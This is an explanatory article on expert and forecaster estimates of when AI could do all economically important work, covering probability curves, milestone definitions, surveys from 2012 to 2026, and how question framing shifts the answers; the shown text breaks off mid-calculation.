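# When AI could do all economically important work: what forecasters say, and how to state a chance of "never"

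## What is being forecast, and how such a forecast is written

Full automation of economic work is the point at which machines could do every task or occupation that people do for pay, at least as well and as cheaply. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen. Researchers have repeatedly asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) about it since 2012, and several forecasters now publish and revise their own estimates. Their answers range from a few years to centuries, and some include a real chance that it will never happen. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) recounts that Donald Michie polled participants in a London lecture series about human-level machine intelligence as early as 1972.

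### Reading one person's forecast

In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

A line drawn through those three points, on a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, is a cumulative probability curve. Its height at any year is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. In symbols, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year of arrival. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2034 has also happened by 2045. The probability of arrival within a given stretch of years is how much the curve rises over those years. Alexander puts 25% on the years 2028 to 2034 and another 25% on 2035 to 2045.

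The year at which the curve crosses 50% is the median, here 2034. This means Alexander thinks arrival by then is as likely as not, which is a weaker statement than "he expects it in 2034". The curve crosses 25% in 2027 and 75% in 2045. These years are the lower and upper quartiles, and half of his probability lies between them. The part far to the right is the tail. A quarter of his probability lies beyond 2045, which he explains mostly as room for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

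Alexander's curve is lopsided, with seven years between the lower quartile and the median and eleven between the median and the upper quartile. Forecasts of this kind usually have that shape because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The most likely year (the mode, where the curve climbs fastest) therefore comes before the median. In his most likely scenario, the milestone arrives in 2031, three years before his median.

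Forecasts are often misunderstood because the mode and the median differ. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the year at 10% to the year at 90%, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects that almost any listener would take "four years", the distance to the median, to mean "between three and five years", when Kokotajlo leaves a one-in-ten chance that the wait exceeds 25 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving at least two points on the curve, such as the years at 20% and 80%, rather than the median alone,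 which seems a sensible minimum.

### What counts as all the work

Alexander's milestone covers knowledge work only, and nine-tenths of those jobs at that. Other forecasters set the bar elsewhere, often under the same name.

The most widely used wordings come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and has repeated since. They first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the later versions in full. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines, with no human help, can do every task better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents are to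 ignore any part of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

Two other surveys of researchers set their thresholds as percentages of tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay.

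The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed meaning. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a much more exact definition. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions).

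| Milestone | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, better than human workers | Counts | Cheaper than people | Aspects where being human is the advantage, such as jury service |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Counts | Cheaper than people | The same |
| Over 90% of tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Economically relevant tasks, better than the median person doing them for pay | Counts | No condition | Up to a tenth of tasks; work that law or culture reserves for people |
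| 90% or 99% of tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Today's paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | Counts | No condition | The last 10% or 1% |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Does not count | At most five times the cost of human labor | All physical work; up to a tenth of the rest |
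| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Most economically valuable work", better than humans | Not stated | Not stated | Whatever falls outside "most", which OpenAI does not define |

Suppose a company sells a system that does all desk work better than nearly any professional, but it charges three times the human wage and the system cannot do physical work. LEAP's panelists should call that AGI. It falls short of HLMI because it cannot wire a house and because people are cheaper. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or number of tasks. So one person can consistently give 2035 for one milestone and 2080 for another. FutureSearch, in a comparison of individual researchers' forecasts, uses a definition that also covers only cognitive labor but requires machines to beat people on quality, speed and cost. The system would fail that definition too because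 of its price.

A share of tasks is also different from a share of jobs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of AI that can do half of a lawyer's tasks but cannot replace the lawyer. Similarly, if machines could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation but none of the remaining tenth, they would reach the 90% milestone without being able to fully automate any occupation. The last few percent of tasks may take most of the time to automate, so 99% may be much harder to reach than its closeness to 90% suggests.

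Grace and colleagues reason that HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines able to do every task could already do every occupation, or would be close to it. Survey respondents nonetheless give dates decades apart for the two. The one real difference in the instructions is that respondents must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" for HLMI but not for FAOL. Someone who thinks a world war might permanently halt AI research must therefore ignore that possibility when forecasting HLMI, but may count it when forecasting FAOL.

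The definitions also differ on whether one machine must do everything. Zhang and colleagues let machines qualify "collectively", so a set of specialised programs would count. LEAP's definition refers to a single commercial system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about both cases, which they called narrow and broadly capable systems.

Abbreviations don't reliably identify the milestone being forecast. HLMI, for example, has been used for machines that can do most professions, 90% of tasks or every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, traces one version of the term to Müller and Bostrom, who ran a survey in 2012. That version requires only that machines carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Zhang and colleagues use HLMI for their 90% milestone.

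### Could do, and does do

Feasibility is the point at which machines could do the work, and adoption is the point at which people use them for it. Adoption can come long after feasibility. Alexander estimates that about 20 years passed between the time PCs became invaluable for most jobs and the time most jobs used them. In that time, firms had to buy the equipment, hire people to maintain it and change how they worked.

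Nearly all the milestones above concern feasibility. In its questions about HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". It counts an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. LEAP's definition also requires that the system be on the market, but not that anyone rely on it.

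The price conditions do not require adoption. If a machine could do an accountant's job for half the salary, the job would meet the ESPAI test even if every accountant still had a job because of licensing rules, long contracts or clients who like their accountant.

Alexander forecasts separately when AI could do the work and when it will actually do it. His "diffusion gap" is the time between the year AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the year it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: a capability exists, then organisations deploy it, then it measurably changes the economy or society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right.

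Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question's wording rules out that reading. Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents misread it the same way, in which case those respondents' answers are later than the question warrants.

### Two ways to ask for the same curve

Few people have a whole probability curve in mind, so survey designers ask for three points on it. A fixed-years question asks how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years, while a fixed-probabilities question asks when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave each format to half of the participants. The fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL.

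A respondent might answer the HLMI question in its fixed-years form with 5%, 20% and 50%, the last being her probability for 40 years. If she has a settled view, her answers in the other format should lie on the same smooth curve, perhaps 10% in 13 years, 50% in 40 years and 90% in 120 years. Real respondents are less consistent, and the choice of format shifts their answers considerably.

Three points leave most of the curve unspecified, so analysts usually fit a standard mathematical shape to each person's answers and then combine the curves into one pooled forecast. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. Adamczewski notes that two parameters can match two of a respondent's points exactly but generally not all three, so the fitted curve can misstate even the probabilities that the respondent gave.

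The two formats also differ for people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive. Someone who puts 30% on "never" can answer a fixed-years question by giving low probabilities. When a fixed-probabilities question asks for the year at 90%, she has no true answer, because her probability never rises above 70%. She can leave the box empty or enter something absurd. Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as an option and capped answers at 5,000 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted any number and afterwards counted figures above 5,000 years as "never".

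### When a forecast has no date

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky summarised a forecast for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% could be nearly all "some time in the 2100s" or nearly all "never", and the published figures fit either reading. Someone who thinks full automation is certain in the end can still doubt that it will happen this century, but can't accept any chance of "never", which rules out every date, however distant.

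The analysis can erase the distinction even where respondents made it. Fitting a gamma curve assumes that the milestone eventually arrives, because the curve approaches 100% whatever the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "strictly speaking of course not true", since a respondent may see some chance that it never happens.

A date can also be missing because people cannot agree whether the event has happened. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. The cloud has a clear outline from the valley, but hikers walking into it see the haze thicken gradually and cannot say at which step they entered. He thinks this ambiguity has already begun. In February 2026 *Nature* carried an argument that current systems should count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he accepts that the matter is debatable. The strictest definitions have less of this problem,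 but someone must still check whether AI can do "every task".

LEAP asks its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The vote gives the question a clear test, but a panelist who answers 60% has left 40% for three different possibilities: AGI comes after 2100, it never comes, or something arguably like it comes without a majority of the panel agreeing that it is AGI.

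The panelists then name a year, assuming the vote does go that way. This conditional date is easy to misread. If the panelist who said 60% gives 2050 as her conditional median, her probability of a majority by 2050 is half of 60%, or 30%.

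## What expert surveys have found since 2012

AI researchers were polling one another about human-level machines decades before the surveys that people now cite. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected the older results before reporting their own survey of 2012 and 2013. In Michie's 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". A quarter of them said more than 50 years, 19% said 50 and 17% said 20, which would have been 1992. (The published points cover only 62% of the group.)

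In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop that launched the field of AI. The organisers asked the audience to vote electronically on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose more than 50 years and 23 chose something sooner.

The form of the question probably explains some of the 41% for "never". Voters had to pick a single answer, so someone who thought "never" slightly more likely than not counted the same as someone who was certain. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" may also include traits such as emotion or consciousness, and a machine could do everyone's job without them. Two small polls at specialist meetings gave much earlier dates. The 2009 poll, with 21 respondents, had a median of 2045 for research at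 the level of a Nobel Prize, and the 2011 poll, with 35, had a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

### Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom wanted to ask about behavior and avoid loaded terms such as "artificial general intelligence", so their version of HLMI required machines to match people in "most human professions". They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years in which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked a box marked "never".

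Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. They came from four groups with very different attitudes to the subject:

| Group | Replies | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
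| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People usually quote the 2040 figure in the bottom row. The second group, who had attended a conference devoted to building general AI, strongly influenced that figure because they made up 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The mean for the whole sample was 2081, much later than the median, because answers can fall thousands of years after the median but only a few decades before it.

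The "never" box is a rare measure of how many specialists doubted that HLMI would ever exist. Twenty-eight people (16.5%) ticked it beside 90%, meaning they thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%. This implies a chance of more than 10% that HLMI will never exist. Seven (4.1%) ticked it beside 50%, which implies a chance of more than 50%, and two (1.2%) ticked it beside 10%, which implies a chance of more than 90%.

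Müller and Bostrom left the "never" replies out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50% figure but makes the 90% figure too early. If the 28 people who ticked "never" for 90% count as later than any date, the median respondent among all 170 is at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year, so the true median for 90% is somewhat later than 2075.

An earlier question on the same form suggests there may have been more firm sceptics. It listed research approaches and asked which would contribute most to HLMI. About thirty respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should also have ticked "never" for all three probabilities, yet only two people ticked it for 10%. Some may have skipped the dates, or used the option to complain about the list. The number who thought HLMI impossible could be anywhere from two to about thirty.

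This survey set a low bar by later standards, because a machine could match a typical worker in most professions and still leave much of the economy to people. Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. So even the people who expected HLMI around 2040 mostly did not expect this to follow straight away. The most cited authors gave only a 50% chance that it would happen within thirty years, while attendees of the general-AI conferences gave 90%.

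### Published researchers, 2016 to 2019

Two of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed had attended conferences organised by one or both men. For the first ESPAI survey in 2016, the organisers instead invited everyone who had published at either of the two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods.

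The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. For FAOL, the version of the question about occupations, it gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122, or by 2138. The 77-year gap has puzzled readers because the two milestones should arrive close together. The way the questions lead up to the date probably explains much of the gap. Respondents from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those from North America put it 74 years away. That 44-year difference is far larger than the 14 years by which the pooled HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2023.

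Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI meetings in the summer of 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks was 2043, 25 years away, and for 99% it was 2068, 50 years away. By these medians, going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years, as long as going from the 2018 level to 90%. Attendees of the meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest, as the comparable group had in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

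Zhang and colleagues again surveyed researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences in late 2019. Their milestone of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks resembles the previous year's 90% milestone, but the pooled date for a 50% chance was 2060, 17 years later. Most of that difference probably arose because the two surveys asked different people, worded the milestone differently and combined the answers in different ways, rather than because researchers changed their minds within a year.

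Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. These respondents' pooled date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that they expected HLMI sooner after three more years of progress.

### The dates move, 2022 to 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with questions as close as possible to those of 2016, and 738 researchers replied. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the findings, put the 50% date for HLMI at 2059, 37 years away. It described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, when HLMI was 45 years away. The wait was that much shorter, but six of the eight years had passed between the surveys, and the date itself had moved only two years earlier. The announcement also acknowledged that leaving out the answers about FAOL biased its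 headline. Those answers gave a date of 2164, 26 years later than the date from the 2016 survey.

The large change in forecasts came with the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, nearly four times as many as in 2022. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. In the results published by Grace and colleagues, respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey by about 12 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL.

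AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI, receiving 1,714 answers, and others about FAOL, receiving 774. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, but their dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. So the groups broadly agreed that full automation might come soon, but disagreed about how long it could take if it did not.

Part of the change from 2022 may come from the sample. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, so the 2023 group worked on a wider range of AI. But the new sample would have to be very different to move the FAOL date by half a century on its own, and the milestone dates for both questions moved in the same direction.

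In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the key finding of surveys of AI researchers. That figure was by then two and a half years old, and the respondents had answered before seeing most of the systems in use when the review came out.

AI Impacts has since released the results of a 2024 survey, which its methods page still listed as "coming soon" in October 2025. The subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", implies that forecast dates moved earlier again, but not by how much. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own list of past surveys shows that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, compared with 1,580 in this one.

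In November 2026, the news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This view about policy doesn't show when they expect full automation. A researcher could hold it because she expects full automation within a few years, or because she thinks that even a small chance of it is too dangerous.

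### The LEAP panel in 2026

The best recent figures come from LEAP, a survey of the same panel every month. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in the summer of 2025 because, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little existing work mapped the full range of views among experts and the public. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, a broader group than the conference authors who answer ESPAI.

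The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published results, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their date for a 50% chance was 2047.

The milestone covers only non-physical work, so the date for all paid work would be later unless robots could already do the physical work by then. The institute has devoted another recent survey wave to robotics.

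The LEAP milestone is demanding in other ways, partly because more than half the panel must agree that a system has met it. A panelist who expects quick progress but long arguments over whether AI has matched the best lawyers should give a later date for this question than for the capability itself.

LEAP's main advantage is being able to follow the same people over time. In its first wave, it asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards rate 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity 8 (of the century), agriculture 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans 10. It repeated the question in the eighth wave, about nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18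 to 7.25.

A year of rapid progress shifted this panel toward larger effects on average, but not every participant moved that way. Fifteen percent raised their forecast by more than a full point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast.

Panelists also forecast results on the time-horizon benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected a time horizon of between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey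 closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

On this question, the public gave a later date than the experts, and the superforecasters gave an earlier one. So the specialists in a survey won't necessarily expect the fastest progress.

People who volunteer for AI forecasting contests expect even earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran an open survey of predictions for 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median entrant expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. That is twenty years before the LEAP experts' conditional date for a milestone that also excludes physical work. The project calls its entrants' timelines "fairly aggressive", and the entrants were about right on 2025 benchmark scores.

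### How the answers have changed

The table compares the surveys' 50% dates. Where a survey asked for a number of years, the date is that number added to the survey year. Only the last row shows opinions formed with knowledge of recent AI systems, and the other rows show what researchers used to think.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
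| ESPAI 2016 | 352 conference authors | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI 2016 | The same survey | FAOL | 2138 | 122 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 | 25 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same survey | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
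| ESPAI 2022 | 738 conference authors | HLMI | 2059 | 37 |
| ESPAI 2022 | The same survey | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| ESPAI 2023 | The same survey | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The forecast dates in the table do not get steadily earlier over time. The earliest comes from the oldest survey, in 2012–13, and the figure from 2026 is three years later than the 2023 figure for HLMI. This is mostly because the forecasts are for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be as good as a typical worker in most professions, while the 2023 survey asked when one would be better and cheaper than people at every task.

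Only the ESPAI surveys repeated the same wording, so they are the best evidence of a change in opinion. Their date for HLMI barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then moved much earlier in 2023. Their date for FAOL moved later in 2022 and earlier in 2023, ending only 22 years before the 2016 date. Surveys that questioned the same people twice suggest smaller changes. Forecasts in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up moved later, if they moved at all, and the LEAP panelists raised their ratings of AI's impact only modestly. Neither follow-up spans the year in which the ESPAI dates jumped, so they don't show that the jump came from a change in who responded.

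Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. Four of the eleven rows above fall between 24 and 28 years, including the oldest and the newest. To some extent, this suggests that experts say "about 25 years" when they don't know. But the milestone became much harder between 2012 and 2023 while the forecast time to reach it stayed about the same, so the later respondents were in effect more optimistic. The LEAP figure is harder to compare because its milestone leaves out physical work, which makes it easier than HLMI, but requires a majority of the panel to agree, which makes it harder.

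No survey since 2012–13 gives a comparable count of people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive. LEAP comes closest, but its median expert leaves a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive by 2100, which includes both later arrival and no arrival at all.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its own employees and the American public mostly the same questions about the next few years of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 staff with those of 10,980 US adults. Anthropic did not ask either group for a date for full automation, but the two groups' expectations for the next few years differed widely.

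More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, reports that employed US adults expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up an average of 28% of their working time by 2030, while staff expected 75%.

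This comparison mixes differences in people's jobs with differences in their views about AI, because each person was answering about their own job. Anthropic's employees mostly write code, run experiments or do other work at a computer, while US workers include nurses, drivers and roofers. Even if everyone agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030, the staff would report a higher share. The question about scientific discovery is a cleaner test because its subject is the same for both groups. On that question, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The difference in jobs can't explain this wide disagreement about capability.

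US adults and staff had similar views of what AI can do today but differed on how much time it saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff. When Anthropic's economists fed each person's answers into their model of the economy, the median US adult's beliefs implied 5.4% growth in US output in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to this gap.

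Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, and conclude that they do not hold different theories of the labor market. A second Anthropic study from the same day suggests how unusual the staff's experience is. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of both studies, puts the hours worked by AI agents at the company at six times those worked by its human employees.

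Experience may not fully explain this. People who expect AI to transform work are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and employees have a financial stake in the answer. A single survey can't show how much of the staff's view comes from experience and how much they already believed when they joined. Even in this group, the average employee expected that AI would still be unable to do a quarter of the job in 2030.

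## How far the survey answers can be trusted

The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The two milestones should nearly coincide, so at least one of the dates is a poor guide to what researchers believe. Both dates also depend on how analysts combine thousands of answers and on which researchers reply. The dates in some older forecasts have now passed, so it is possible to check how well people in this field forecast.

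### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues report a gap of more than sixty years between answers about occupations and answers about tasks in all three surveys they compare, and say they do not know what causes it. Chance is an unlikely cause, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

One possible cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the pooled figures that Adamczewski recalculated, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051. As a rough test, suppose the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group about a world without disruption. They would then give at least a 50% chance by 2051 in that world. Since their overall figure is 20%, they would have to put the chance of such a world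 at 40% or less. That means they would see at least a 60% chance of a war or other disaster big enough to hold up AI within 28 years. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average one is.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automatable, so they had already committed to a late date when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group didn't do this exercise. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier, as we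 would expect if respondents based their FAOL date on their date for the last occupation.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that the HLMI group had not thought about the hardest tasks. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They put HLMI 24 years away, even though HLMI would be able to do every task, including that one. The pooled dates for surgeon and AI researcher are also later than the date for HLMI. If respondents meant their answers about single jobs, those answers imply that 2047 is too early for HLMI.

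Respondents may also have understood the words "task" and "occupation" differently. A "task" could suggest something small and self-contained, like folding laundry or writing a history essay, which both appear elsewhere in the survey. An occupation includes deciding which tasks need doing and dealing with problems. Grace and colleagues say participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions imply, but the survey doesn't test this. One suggestion in a discussion of *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* on the forum LessWrong is that high initial costs or legal limits could make the automation of jobs lag behind that of tasks. Neither should matter to a respondent who has read the question, because both definitions require machines to be cheaper and exclude the question of adoption.

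Answers to another question support the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each person reported, the median time to human level would be 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This is weak evidence, since AI could match people in most research areas and still fail at some jobs. But it suggests that researchers did not base the FAOL date on what they have seen in their own work.

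Question order is probably the largest cause of the gap. A future survey could easily test this by asking the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

### Years or probabilities

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities shifts the answers too. Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Format | Median answers |
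|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%, and their answers did not reach 50% until 40 years.

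The two groups' FAOL answers are less contradictory than they look. One group gave a 10% chance within 50 years, and the other gave a 50% chance within 70. But the second group also gave a 10% chance within 40 years. If the chance rises evenly between years 40 and 70, that group's answers imply about 23% within 50 years, so the choice of format roughly doubles the probability at that date.

Adamczewski also finds the effect for retail salespeople, so it doesn't come only from the vagueness of "every task". In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do that job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

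AI Impacts has consistently found that asking about fixed years produces later forecasts than asking about fixed probabilities, but nobody has shown why. The fixed-probabilities question may lead people to give earlier dates, because asking for the year at which the chance reaches 90% implies that it will get that high. The fixed-years question lets people express doubt easily by writing zero. Its longest time horizon is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in the 2016 survey, as Grace and colleagues explain, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

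After curve fitting, the 50% date for HLMI in the 2023 survey is 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts the date by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts pools the two formats, so its headline date falls between two inconsistent sets of answers. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates because the mixture of formats stays the same. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

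### Asking what the panel will say

LEAP has had a different problem with wording. Its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching a "rapid" scenario by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) recounts that AI in that scenario writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress by then, not how likely the scenario was.

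The blogger titotal explains why the difference matters. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it had not. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36,

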